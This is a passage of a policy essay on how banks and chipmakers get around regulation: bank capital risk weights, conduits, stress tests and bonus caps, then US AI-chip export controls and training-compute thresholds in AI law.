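With $8 million of capital, a bank could hold $100 million of company loans or $500 million of triple-A mortgage securities. If a dollar of capital costs the bank 10 cents a year more than a dollar of debt, the capital requirement adds 0.8 percentage points a year to the cost of funding the loans but only 0.16 percentage points to the cost of funding the securities.

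A risk weight is therefore a product rule that works by changing how expensive an asset is to hold. The capital requirement covers the whole bank, but someone has to set a risk weight for each kind of asset, and banks will move towards any asset whose weight is too low. A bank with $100 million of ordinary mortgages could turn them into securities, keep the triple-A part, and need less than half as much capital for almost the same exposure to house prices.

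### Vehicles off the balance sheet

Before 2008, many large banks avoided most of the capital charge by using separate companies called conduits. A conduit bought loans and securities that took three to five years to repay. It raised the money by selling asset-backed commercial paper, debt that it usually had to replace within 30 days. Money market funds bought much of this paper because the bank that ran the conduit guaranteed it.

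*Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) showed that banks saved capital through the form of guarantee they chose. Under a credit guarantee, the bank had to pay investors whatever happened to the assets, and it needed as much capital as if it owned them. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank had to pay only if the assets were not in default. US regulators required no capital for liquidity guarantees before 2004, and a tenth of the normal amount after that. But banks defined default so that the commercial paper almost always matured before the assets counted as in default, so investors could take their money out as soon as they got worried.

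A bank normally needed $800 million of capital to hold $10 billion of company loans. If it put the loans in a conduit with a liquidity guarantee, it needed at most $80 million. A 5 percent loss on the loans would cost the bank $500 million either way.

In July 2007 conduits had $1.3 trillion of commercial paper outstanding. That August the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities, and money market funds began refusing to buy new paper from conduits. By December the total had fallen to $833 billion. The banks had to support the conduits, and every investor with a liquidity guarantee was repaid. Acharya and colleagues estimate that the banks lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, assuming the conduits' assets lost 5 to 15 percent of their value. Citigroup's conduits were about as large as its tier 1 capital, and those of the Dutch bank ABN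 Amro were more than twice as large as its own.

There is good evidence that banks set up conduits to reduce the capital they had to hold. Spain and Portugal required as much capital for assets in a conduit as for assets on the balance sheet, and their banks didn't sponsor any conduits. In the United States, growth in conduits stalled in late 2001, when accounting officials began reviewing them after the collapse of the energy company Enron. It resumed in late 2004, after bank regulators had confirmed the lower capital charge. Banks with less equity relative to their total assets made more use of liquidity guarantees, but not of credit guarantees, which didn't reduce required capital. Two countries are a small sample, but the difference between the two guarantees is hard to explain without the capital rule.

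The conduits let banks take on more risk while their reported capital ratios stayed healthy. Because so many conduits had to replace their debt at the same time, the banks got into trouble together.

### Banks' own risk models

The next version of the international rules, Basel II, was meant to replace the crude categories. Large banks could use their own models to estimate each borrower's chance of default, if their supervisor approved the models, and they needed more capital for riskier borrowers. This avoids giving the same weight to very different loans, but it also lets a bank supply the number that determines its own capital requirement.

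Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the change to model-based capital requirements in Germany, which began in 2007. Supervisors approved models for one portfolio at a time, so a company could have loans from two banks when only one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement. Both banks estimated the company's chance of defaulting within a year. For the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 percent lower than those that did not. For a typical loan, this reduced the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

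The loans with lower risk estimates had similar or higher losses, so better models probably don't explain the lower estimates. Banks also charged similar or higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the risk. The underreporting was worse at banks that were short of capital. Estimates for existing borrowers changed little when the new rules started to apply to them, so banks do not seem to have simply entered lower numbers for their old loans. The models performed worst on loans made after the reform. Lenders may have learned which borrowers the model rated as safer than they were, though the data can't show this directly.

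If the requirement had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 percent. Only the largest banks adopted the models, because setting them up was expensive. These banks then expanded their lending by about 9 percent relative to other banks. The reform probably made the system more dependent on large banks with too little capital, although Behn and colleagues did not weigh this against the benefits of the extra lending.

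Regulators have since limited how much a bank can gain from using its own models. Under a 2017 revision of the Basel standards, a bank's models can't reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of what the standard weights would give. If the standard weights give €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion. The bank would gain nothing by lowering its estimates further, but it could still buy assets whose standard weights are too low. The EU began phasing in this floor in 2025 and plans to finish in 2030. In July 2023, US regulators proposed going further and barring large banks from using their own models for credit risk. Banks opposed the plan, and in 2024 the Federal Reserve said it would revise the proposal.

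### What banks do when the requirement rises

In October 2011 the European Banking Authority told 61 banks to raise their core capital to 9 percent of risk-weighted assets by June 2012. In each country, it selected banks from largest to smallest until they covered at least half of the national banking sector. Some selected banks were therefore smaller than banks left out in other countries, which let researchers compare the two groups.

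A bank with €7 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets can reach a 9 percent capital ratio by raising €2 billion, or by cutting its risk-weighted assets to about €78 billion. The European Banking Authority asked some banks to raise capital. *Bank Response to Higher Capital Requirements* (Mosk 2018), which summarizes a study by Mosk, Reint Gropp, Steven Ongena and Carlo Wix, reports that these banks cut their assets instead. Their capital ratios rose by 1.9 percentage points more than those of other banks, but the amount of capital grew by 19 percent in both groups.

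The banks on the list also cut their supply of syndicated loans, which several banks make together, by 17 percentage points relative to the others. Companies that relied on these banks then had asset growth 4 points lower and investment growth 6 points lower than other companies. Other lenders did not replace all of the lost credit, especially for companies without a stock market listing. This low leakage, usually a good sign in a study of risk, meant that some companies had to go without loans. Mosk suggests telling banks how much new capital to raise, as the US authorities did in 2009, so that they can't comply by shrinking.

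Some of the improvement in the banks' capital also came from how they calculated it. Gropp, Mosk and colleagues (2020), in *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, found that banks used their discretion in the calculation to increase their official capital without a matching increase in the equity in their accounts.

Bostandzic, Irresberger and colleagues (2021), in *Do Capital Requirements Make Banks Safer?*, used the same episode to examine the banks' risk. The official ratios improved, but none of the other measures did. Several got worse, including a measure based on the z-score and an estimate of a bank's capital shortfall in a market crash. They attribute this mainly to a fall in the banks' market value as profitability declined, and found no sign that rating agencies thought bailouts had become less likely.

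Some of these results may exaggerate the damage. When a bank's share price falls, any measure based on its market value shows a smaller capital cushion, even if its loans are no riskier. The European debt crisis was also at its height, and the banks on the list may have suffered more from it, although comparisons within countries gave similar results. The study is good evidence that the official ratios overstated the improvement, but weaker evidence that the requirement made the banks more dangerous.

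British evidence on requirements for individual banks is a little more encouraging. *The impact of changes in bank capital requirements*, a Bank of England paper, found that a one-percentage-point rise in a bank's required capital ratio raised its actual ratio by about half a point. Banks added some capital, mostly a weaker kind consisting largely of long-term debt, and moved towards assets with lower risk weights. Whether those assets were safer depends on how accurate the weights were.

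The US banks that the government approved for aid in 2008 ended up with higher capital ratios but riskier portfolios. In a 2012 draft, Duchin and Sosyura estimated that these banks' ratio of capital to assets rose 13.6 percent and their default risk rose 21.4 percent, relative to similar banks that the government turned down.

However, the extra capital doesn't seem to have caused the risk-taking. Banks that were approved for the money but never took it moved into risky assets just as much. Approval probably made banks expect another rescue if they got into trouble again. This makes the study weak evidence against capital requirements, which don't normally come with a promise of rescue. Bostandzic and colleagues also cite Berger and others, who found lower systemic risk at the banks that received aid, particularly the larger and safer ones.

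Capital seems to help once a crisis has started. Berger and Bouwman (2013) found that US banks with more capital were more likely to survive banking crises. Jordà, Richter, Schularick and Taylor (2021) found that, among 17 advanced economies since 1870, countries whose banks had more capital were no less likely to have a financial crisis but recovered from it faster. Banks chose much of this capital for themselves, so neither study tests a capital rule. Together with the European evidence, however, they suggest that regulators should worry less about the capital ratio and more about whether banks have raised more money from their owners.

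### What an unweighted ratio adds

A leverage ratio compares a bank's capital with its total assets, without risk weights, so a bank can't improve it by relabelling an asset or changing a model. Acharya and colleagues cite research showing that leverage ratios predicted bank share prices in the 2007–2010 crisis better than risk-weighted ratios did.

The disadvantage of a leverage ratio is that it requires the same capital for safe and risky assets. Suppose a bank has $50 million of Treasury bonds and $50 million of company loans. It needs $4 million of capital under an 8 percent risk-weighted requirement and $5 million under a 5 percent leverage ratio. The bank could exchange $12.5 million of its Treasury bonds for company loans and still need only $5 million. Beyond that point, the risk-weighted requirement is the higher of the two, and it rises with every further loan. Each rule therefore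 limits the easiest way of getting around the other.

Banks do respond in this way, but apparently not enough to cancel the benefit. Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang studied EU banks and found that those close to the leverage limit took somewhat more risk, but the extra capital more than offset it. Choi, Holcomb and Morgan found that large US banks close to a similar limit bought riskier securities, but their overall risk did not clearly rise. Both results are more favourable than most of the evidence on risk-weighted requirements.

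A leverage ratio still depends on which assets count. US banks had to meet one before 2008, but they kept conduits out of the calculation by selling outsiders the first slice of a conduit's expected losses, equal to about 0.1 percent of its assets. Accountants then no longer treated the conduit as part of the bank. Citibank restructured two conduits with $93 billion of commercial paper this way and kept less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet. The international leverage ratio introduced after the crisis also counts many off-balance-sheet exposures.

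US regulators have made the leverage ratio less strict for the largest banks. Their parent companies used to need capital equal to 5 percent of total exposure, which was a basic 3 percent plus a fixed 2 percent. Since April 2026, half of the bank's surcharge for systemic importance has replaced the fixed 2 percent, so a bank with a 2 percent surcharge needs 4 percent. Regulators wanted to stop the ratio from discouraging banks from holding and trading Treasury bonds. The ratio has this drawback because it ignores risk, but loosening it also makes the banks more dependent on risk weights.

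### Whether disclosure changes risk-taking

Transparency rules rely on someone reading the information and acting on it. If investors can see that a bank is making bad loans, they can charge it more interest or refuse to lend to it. But they have little reason to look if they expect the government to rescue the bank.

The best evidence comes from securitised loans. In 2013, the European Central Bank began to require data on each loan behind the asset-backed securities that banks offered it as collateral. Ertan, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman (2017) found that loans made under this requirement defaulted less often and lost less money when they defaulted. Banks that had to report on their loans may have collected better information about borrowers, or turned down loans that would have looked bad. This is a success by the product test, but we cannot infer from it how risky the bank as a whole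 became, because the bank could have taken more risk in loans it did not plan to securitise.

Disclosure is also useful only if it is accurate. Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015) compared what sellers of US mortgage securities told investors before the crisis with other records of the same loans. The sellers had overstated the borrower's stake in the house in 7 to 14 percent of cases, usually by leaving out a second mortgage. These loans defaulted far more often than similar loans that the sellers had described accurately. Investors had plenty of data but trusted it too much, and they had not paid less for the securities that contained the misreported loans.

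In 2014 the SEC adopted rules requiring loan-level data for publicly offered securities backed by mortgages, car loans and some other debts. The rules don't apply to private sales to institutions, which is how issuers now sell nearly all new US mortgage securities that lack government backing. Most of this market was already private before the rules took effect, so they can't have caused the whole shift, but they give issuers a reason not to return to public offerings.

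The evidence on whole banks is mostly correlational. Nier and Baumann (2006) found that banks that disclosed more also held more capital. Disclosure may have pushed them to hold more, but well-run banks may also be more willing to disclose.

### Ratings that issuers pay for

Most investors rely on rating agencies to judge risk rather than reading loan files themselves. Until about 1970, the agencies sold their ratings to investors. They then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, which gave the agencies a reason to keep those companies happy.

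Moody's was already charging bond issuers for ratings in the early 1970s, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) used this difference as a natural experiment and compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's ratings were lower than Moody's until it also began charging issuers, and then the gap closed. Its ratings rose only for bonds where it had the strongest incentive to rate generously, which were those that promised higher fees or were of lower quality.

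Competition between rating agencies doesn't necessarily make ratings more accurate. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, ratings from the other two went up and became worse at predicting default. Issuers can shop around, which inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies are each equally likely to rate a security one grade too high or one grade too low, independently of each other. An issuer that sees all three ratings and publishes only the best will get an inflated rating seven times out of eight.

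According to the US commission that investigated the 2008 financial crisis, Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. Regulators had made inflated ratings more harmful by using ratings to set the risk weights in capital rules. A bank's overall capital requirement therefore depended on private companies' opinions of individual products, and an inflated rating reduced the capital the bank needed.

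The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required US agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules, so US banks could no longer use ratings to lower their capital requirements. International rules still allow ratings, and issuers still pay for them. Congress also asked the SEC to study having an independent body choose the rating agency for each security, but the SEC did not adopt the idea, and nobody knows whether it would reduce ratings inflation in practice.

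### Stress tests

A stress test estimates how much capital a bank would lose in a hypothetical crisis. In the United States, the Federal Reserve writes a scenario with figures for variables such as unemployment, house prices and interest rates, and uses its own models to project each large bank's losses and income. If a bank's core capital falls from 12 to 9 percent of risk-weighted assets in the scenario, the bank must hold the basic minimum of 4.5 percent, plus the 3 percentage points it lost, plus about a year's dividends.

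Stress tests can catch risks that fixed risk weights miss. If a bank replaces safe company loans with risky ones, its risk-weighted assets may not change. But if the bank loses an extra percentage point of capital on the risky loans in the test scenario, its capital requirement rises by a point. A stress test might therefore have caught some of the changes that Duchin and Sosyura found.

A stress test can only reveal risks that would cause losses in the chosen scenario. The Fed's severe scenario in 2022 was a deep recession with falling interest rates, which raise the value of long-term government bonds. Silicon Valley Bank failed the following March, after rising rates caused large losses on its bonds and its depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The bank had grown so quickly that the Fed had not yet begun to stress-test it, but the 2022 scenario would not have revealed its main weakness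 anyway.

Banks also try to look good on stress tests. Cornett, Minnick, Schorno and Tehranian (2020) found that US banks raised their capital ratios in the quarter when the test began and let much of the increase disappear afterwards. In the EU, banks make the loss projections themselves, subject to official checks. Niepmann and Stebunovs compared the EU tests of 2014 and 2016 and found that the banks whose losses would have increased most under the new scenario changed their models in the ways that most reduced projected losses. This resembles the German evidence on default estimates and suggests that regulators should run the models themselves.

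Regulators also have to decide how much to tell banks about stress tests. Glasserman and Tangirala found that the Fed's results were quite predictable from one year to the next, so a bank could learn which assets had low projected losses. Banks sued the Fed in December 2024 over the secrecy of its models. In October 2025 the Fed proposed publishing the models and asking for comments on the scenarios in advance. This would make it easier for outsiders to find mistakes, but also for banks to buy assets whose risks the models underestimate, which could increase leakage.

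The tests seem to have made banks lend more cautiously. Bostandzic and colleagues cite a study finding that tested banks lent less to reduce their credit risk, and two others finding cuts in business lending. One of these, by Cortés and colleagues, found that tested banks pulled back from small businesses in riskier areas, but total small-business lending did not fall because smaller banks that the Fed didn't test increased their share. The large banks became safer by this measure, and some of the risk moved to banks whose failure would probably do less damage. That may well be an improvement for the system, but the study did not measure whether it was.

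### The cap on bankers' bonuses

From 2014 the EU limited senior bankers' bonuses to the amount of their fixed pay, or twice that if shareholders agreed, to change the incentives of the people who take the risks. A large bonus can encourage gambling in the same way as limited liability, because the banker shares in the gains but not the losses.

The cap applied to the ratio of bonus to salary, not to total pay, so a bank could comply by raising salaries. For example, a trader on a salary of €200,000 might expect a bonus of €800,000. With a limit of twice fixed pay, the bank can keep the total at €1 million by paying a salary of about €333,000 and a bonus of €667,000. The trader then has less to gain from a risky bet but also less to lose if it goes wrong, and the bank must pay about €133,000 more in salary even in a terrible year.

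Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2023) found that banks raised executives' fixed pay to make up for the EU's cap on bonuses. They found no fall in risk-taking at the bank level, though they describe this evidence as only suggestive. Some banks also paid new allowances that they could change from year to year, and in October 2014 the European Banking Authority said most of these were really bonuses.

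The bonus cap was effectively a product rule for pay, and banks responded by raising the closest substitute, fixed salaries. The UK abolished its version in October 2023, partly because regulators preferred bonuses that a bank could hold back for years and cancel if a trade went bad. That approach more directly targets the incentive to take risks, but there is little evidence on whether the delay is long enough, or whether banks cancel bonuses often enough, to make traders more careful.

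### The debate over firms and activities

In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act let the Financial Stability Oversight Council place nonbank firms under Federal Reserve supervision. In 2013 and 2014 the council chose the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and the lender GE Capital. A court overturned the decision on MetLife in 2016. CLS Blue Sky Blog reports that the council released GE Capital in 2016, AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, as officials in several countries were turning towards rules on activities instead of individual firms.

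GE Capital shed its designation as a systemically important firm by selling most of its business. Regulated banks such as Wells Fargo bought some of it, and a Canadian pension fund bought the unit that lent to companies owned by private equity firms. The sales made GE Capital much less dangerous, but their effect on risk across the financial system depended on the buyers, as it did when banks sold leveraged loans.

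Rules on activities have a different weakness in the United States, because the Financial Stability Oversight Council can only recommend them to other agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Activities-Based Regulation and Systemic Risk*, it did so only once in its early years, when it asked the SEC in 2012 to reform money market funds. The SEC's 2014 reforms let some funds charge fees or suspend withdrawals when their easily sold assets fell below 30 percent of the total. In March 2020, investors withdrew faster from funds approaching that threshold, and the Fed had to support the industry again. The SEC later stopped tying fees and suspensions to the threshold.

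The council's policy has changed with the administration. In 2019 it decided to try rules on activities first and to single out firms only as a last resort. In 2023 it dropped that order of preference. In December 2025 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who chairs the council, said it should pay more attention to whether regulation was holding back growth. By then the council had not singled out any new nonbank firm since MetLife. Most of the firms it had singled out left the regime within five years, so it is impossible to say how well long-term supervision of such firms would work.

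Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) also disagree on this question. *Fintech regulation* argues for more rules for firms. Another BIS paper, reported in Central Banking's *Global big tech regulation needed, says BIS paper*, calls rules on activities a good starting point for regulating big technology companies. Much of the disagreement is about fairness. A bank and a fund that make the same loan may feel entitled to the same rules, but a loss at the bank can do far more damage to other firms. Borio and colleagues argue that a regulator concerned with systemic risk has no reason to treat the two alike.

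Firms can also get around rules that depend on characteristics of the firm itself. The largest banks must hold extra capital based on their size and connections. For many of these banks, regulators measured both at the end of the year. Behn and other economists found that these banks cut back the measured activities just before the year ended. In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead, so that a bank would have to stay smaller for longer to benefit.

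### Which alternatives leak less

Rules seem harder to avoid when they cover every way of holding a risk and don't rely on the firm's own measurements. Spain and Portugal's capital charge on conduits is the clearest example, though it covers only two countries and one product. A leverage ratio combined with risk weights also works fairly well, as does a stress test that the regulator runs with its own models. These are all capital rules for banks, and tightening them can push lending to other firms, as it did with US mortgages.

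Banks usually get around risk weights used alone in a different way from product bans. They stay within the rule by choosing assets with low weights or by underestimating their own risk. The bonus cap and the year-end surcharge have the same problem. Regulators should still use capital requirements, because a bank that actually has more of its owners' money at stake can absorb a loss from any product, including one that nobody thought to ban.

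Several of the measures that critics of product rules favor most have hardly been tried. There is no good estimate of how much disclosure reduces a bank's total risk. Independent assignment of rating agencies and Kane's plan to make bankers and officials answerable to taxpayers both remain proposals. These measures address the motive for taking risk, so they might push less of it elsewhere than product rules do, but so far that is a prediction from theory.

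## What has happened under AI rules aimed at one capability, model or chip

The oldest of these rules are US limits on selling AI chips to China, which began in 2022. Laws covering only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power came next, and limits on a single ability, such as helping with cyberattacks, are the newest.

AI can fall outside a rule on one capability, model or chip in two ways. A company may redesign a product to fall just under the limit, much as banks swapped barred mortgage securities for structured notes. Or engineers may find a better way to build AI that happens to score low on whatever the rule measures. Both reduce what the rule covers, but only the redesign is leakage, because engineers would have found the better method even without the rule.

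### Nvidia's A800 and H800

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. According to ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China* (2022), the requirement also covered any future chip that matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its links to other chips. The requirement affected about $400 million of sales that quarter.

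A general rule followed in October. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) to keep advanced computing out of China's weapons programmes, military planning and surveillance. A chip needed a licence only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and also had a computing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations the chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 4,800. Officials would presume that most applications should be denied.

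The A100 does 312 trillion such operations a second, for a score of 4,992, and its links run at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia could therefore escape the rule by slightly lowering either the score or the link speed, and it chose the link speed. The Express Tribune reports that the A800, which Nvidia offered in China as an alternative, exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia said the chip met the government's "clear test for reduced export control". It later made the H800 from the faster H100 by cutting the link speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second, but left the computing score at more than three times the limit.

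Nvidia's decision to sell China a chip with slower links is the clearest case so far of a company deliberately avoiding an AI rule. It was legal, and Nvidia had no other reason to sell such a chip. Fortune (2023) described it as a clever tweak and a new label for the Chinese market.

Slower links do make training take longer. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips, which regularly have to wait for each other's results. Suppose one training step on A100s takes 80 milliseconds of computing and 10 of waiting. On A800s the wait grows to 15 milliseconds, and the step takes about 6 percent longer. If the wait on A100s were 30 milliseconds instead, the step would take about 14 percent longer on A800s. In both cases the limit slows training modestly, and good engineers can reduce the delay by having the chips compute while they exchange data. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this for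 its V3 model, which it trained on 2,048 H800s, according to its technical report of December 2024.

### The revision of 2023 and the H20

BIS closed the gap a year later. It said it had acted because chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that the October 2023 rule replaced link speed with performance density, the computing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density test makes it harder to supply the same computing power with more, smaller chips. According to Export Compliance Daily, a data-centre chip now needed a licence if it scored 4,800 or more, or if it scored at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. A second set of limits covered somewhat weaker chips. Nvidia told investors that the government had applied the rule to the A800 and H800 immediately, weeks ahead of schedule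 (Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023)).

Nvidia then designed the H20. The figures below come from Nvidia's specifications and, for the H20, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which reported the chip's design in November 2023.

| Chip | Computing score | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Performance density | Above the 2022 limits? | Above the 2023 limits? |
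|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

The H20 fell just below two of the limits for weaker chips, which started at a score of 2,400 and a density of 3.2. The rule no longer covered link speed, so the H20's links ran at full speed again. The chip could also read its memory faster than an H100, which helps when a model is answering questions rather than being trained. By February 2024 Nvidia was shipping chips to China that needed no licence under the new rule (South China Morning Post's *Tech war*).

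This looks like Kane's cycle of rule, avoidance and revised rule, completed in about a year. But the second substitute chip was much weaker than the first. The H800 kept all of the H100's computing power, while the H20 had only 15 percent of it, so a company training a large model would have needed nearly seven H20s to match the raw computing power of one H800.

Nvidia's sales also suggest that the second rule mattered much more than the first. Fortune (2024) reports that China's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell to a mid-single-digit percentage in early 2024, from as much as 25 percent. Total data-centre revenue was growing fast, from $3.8 billion in the quarter to October 2022 to $14.5 billion a year later and $18.4 billion in the quarter after that. If China's share was 25 percent in the first two periods and 5 percent in the third, sales to China rose from about $1 billion to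 $3.6 billion under the 2022 rule, then fell to $0.9 billion under the 2023 rule. Chinese companies had probably been stockpiling before the rule tightened, which would exaggerate the fall.

In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 too. According to Nvidia's filing that month, the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed. Officials had brought back the kind of measure they dropped in 2023. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 chips and orders it no longer needed (Game Industry Library 2025, summarising Nvidia's quarterly report). The government later agreed to grant licences, and President Trump said Nvidia would hand over 15 percent of the revenue. Nvidia still left H20 sales out of its forecast (Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat*), and by that October it had earned only about $50 million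 from licensed H20s.

### The H200 and the two governments

US policy then loosened. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which has the same computing score as the H100 and more memory. Under a January 2026 rule described in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), officials would consider each application for chips of this class instead of presuming refusal. The rule limited shipments to China to half of what the seller shipped to US customers, and required an independent US laboratory to test the chips and buyers to screen their own customers.

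Few H200s reached China at first, largely because the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying them. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that ten companies had permission to buy up to 75,000 chips each but held back after guidance from Beijing. In July, Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) reported that the US official in charge of export controls had told Congress that very few had arrived. The first deliveries came in August, under import licences that China granted case by case. Each buyer had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

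People can therefore support almost any view of the policy by choosing which number to cite. According to House records, BIS approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, but the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026)). Financial Express says about 600,000 H200s were later in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026, about 2 percent of its revenue. In November, Nvidia stopped shipping these chips and gave no reason (CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*).

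Comparing sales before and after each US rule can't separate the effects of US policy from those of Chinese policy. If Chinese firms bought few H20s in late 2025 because Beijing told them not to, the drop in sales is weak evidence of what the US licence requirement did. The rules also weren't independent of the companies they affected. Nvidia's top lawyer told a House committee on 2 December 2026 that the Commerce Department had shown Nvidia its proposed conditions for H200 sales, and that Nvidia had then asked Alibaba and ByteDance for comments. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether officials adopted any of the changes they suggested.

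### Renting the chips instead

A company that can't buy a chip may still be able to rent it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips after the controls tightened, as data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers. This appeared to be legal. BIS had earlier advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)).

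Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an October 2026 estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that rented chips abroad supply 24 percent of China's AI computing power. The leakage rate is a different measure, the share of the computing power removed by the controls that renting replaces, and it depends on how much China would have had without them. Suppose Chinese companies use 100 units, 76 at home and 24 rented abroad, and would have rented nothing without the controls. If they would otherwise have had 200 units at home, the controls removed 124 and renting replaced 24 of them, so leakage is 19 percent. If they would have had 110 at home, the controls removed 34 and leakage is 71 percent. In practice, some of the renting would have happened anyway, since companies such as ByteDance have many users in Southeast Asia and want data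 centres near them.

The government has extended the rule to rentals. Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will give Chinese-owned companies computing power above a set amount (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)). The limit is a combined score of 12 million, or about 758 H100s. At 40 percent of peak speed, that many chips would take just over a year to do 10^25 operations, the amount that triggers extra duties under EU law. The rule adds up the chips in data centres that share work, and it can apply to chips already installed if their use changes (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). In this way it resembles a financial rule based on exposure instead of ownership. It doesn't apply to chips in US data centres, and Mint reports an exemption for social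 media and other commercial uses.

Some chips also reach China illegally, though nobody outside the trade knows how many. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Blackwell chips, a newer Nvidia line that the US bars from China. If the method is reliable, it shows which chips the developers used, but not where those chips were. A Blackwell chip that a Chinese company rented in Malaysia would presumably leave the same pattern as one smuggled into Shenzhen.

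Chinese-made chips are another substitute. China was trying to build its own chip industry long before 2022, so some of the growth in Chinese chips would have happened without the controls. But the controls made Nvidia's supply unreliable, which gave Chinese buyers a stronger reason to switch. Beijing's limits on imports also encouraged them to switch.

### Training-compute thresholds

For most language models, the number of operations that counts towards a training-compute threshold is roughly

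$$C\approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model that take part in each calculation, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. It can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold. SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. An H100 chip running at 40 percent of its peak speed does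 about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10,000 of them would reach the EU threshold in about a month and the SB 1047 compute threshold in about ten months.

The threshold is useful because a developer can estimate C before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model can do. But C could stop tracking ability, and OpenAI's o1 models, announced in September 2024, showed one way this could happen. OpenAI trained o1 to work through a problem at length before replying, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. According to the announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, o1's results improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. On a hard mathematics exam for US high-school students, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on its first attempt, compared with 12 percent for OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-4o.

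OpenAI also released o1-mini, a smaller and much cheaper model, which solved 70 percent of the math problems, compared with 45 percent for o1-preview, the early version of the larger model then available to users. A threshold based on size alone would rank these two models in the wrong order for mathematics, although o1-mini had less general knowledge.

The EU threshold covers part of this change. Under the Act's preamble, training compute includes compute used before release to improve a model, such as for fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. Reinforcement learning therefore counts toward the threshold, but the compute a model uses to reason after release does not. A model with 100 billion parameters does about 10^14 operations to write a 500-token answer. If it first reasons for 50,000 tokens, it does about a hundred times as many.

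*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, September 2025) estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, the weaker model it had released six months earlier. OpenAI was getting more from additional compute in reinforcement learning than from making the base model bigger, so it focused on reinforcement learning. A compute threshold set between the two models would therefore have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5. The estimate is uncertain because OpenAI hadn't published either model's training compute. Epoch AI also expected the drop in compute to be temporary, because developers would soon scale up reinforcement learning too.

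None of this looks like avoidance. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to build models that reason, and SB 1047 never became law. The same goes for the steady improvement in training methods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If a certain ability takes C₀ operations today, then after t months it takes

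$$C(t)=C_0\,2^{-t/8}$$

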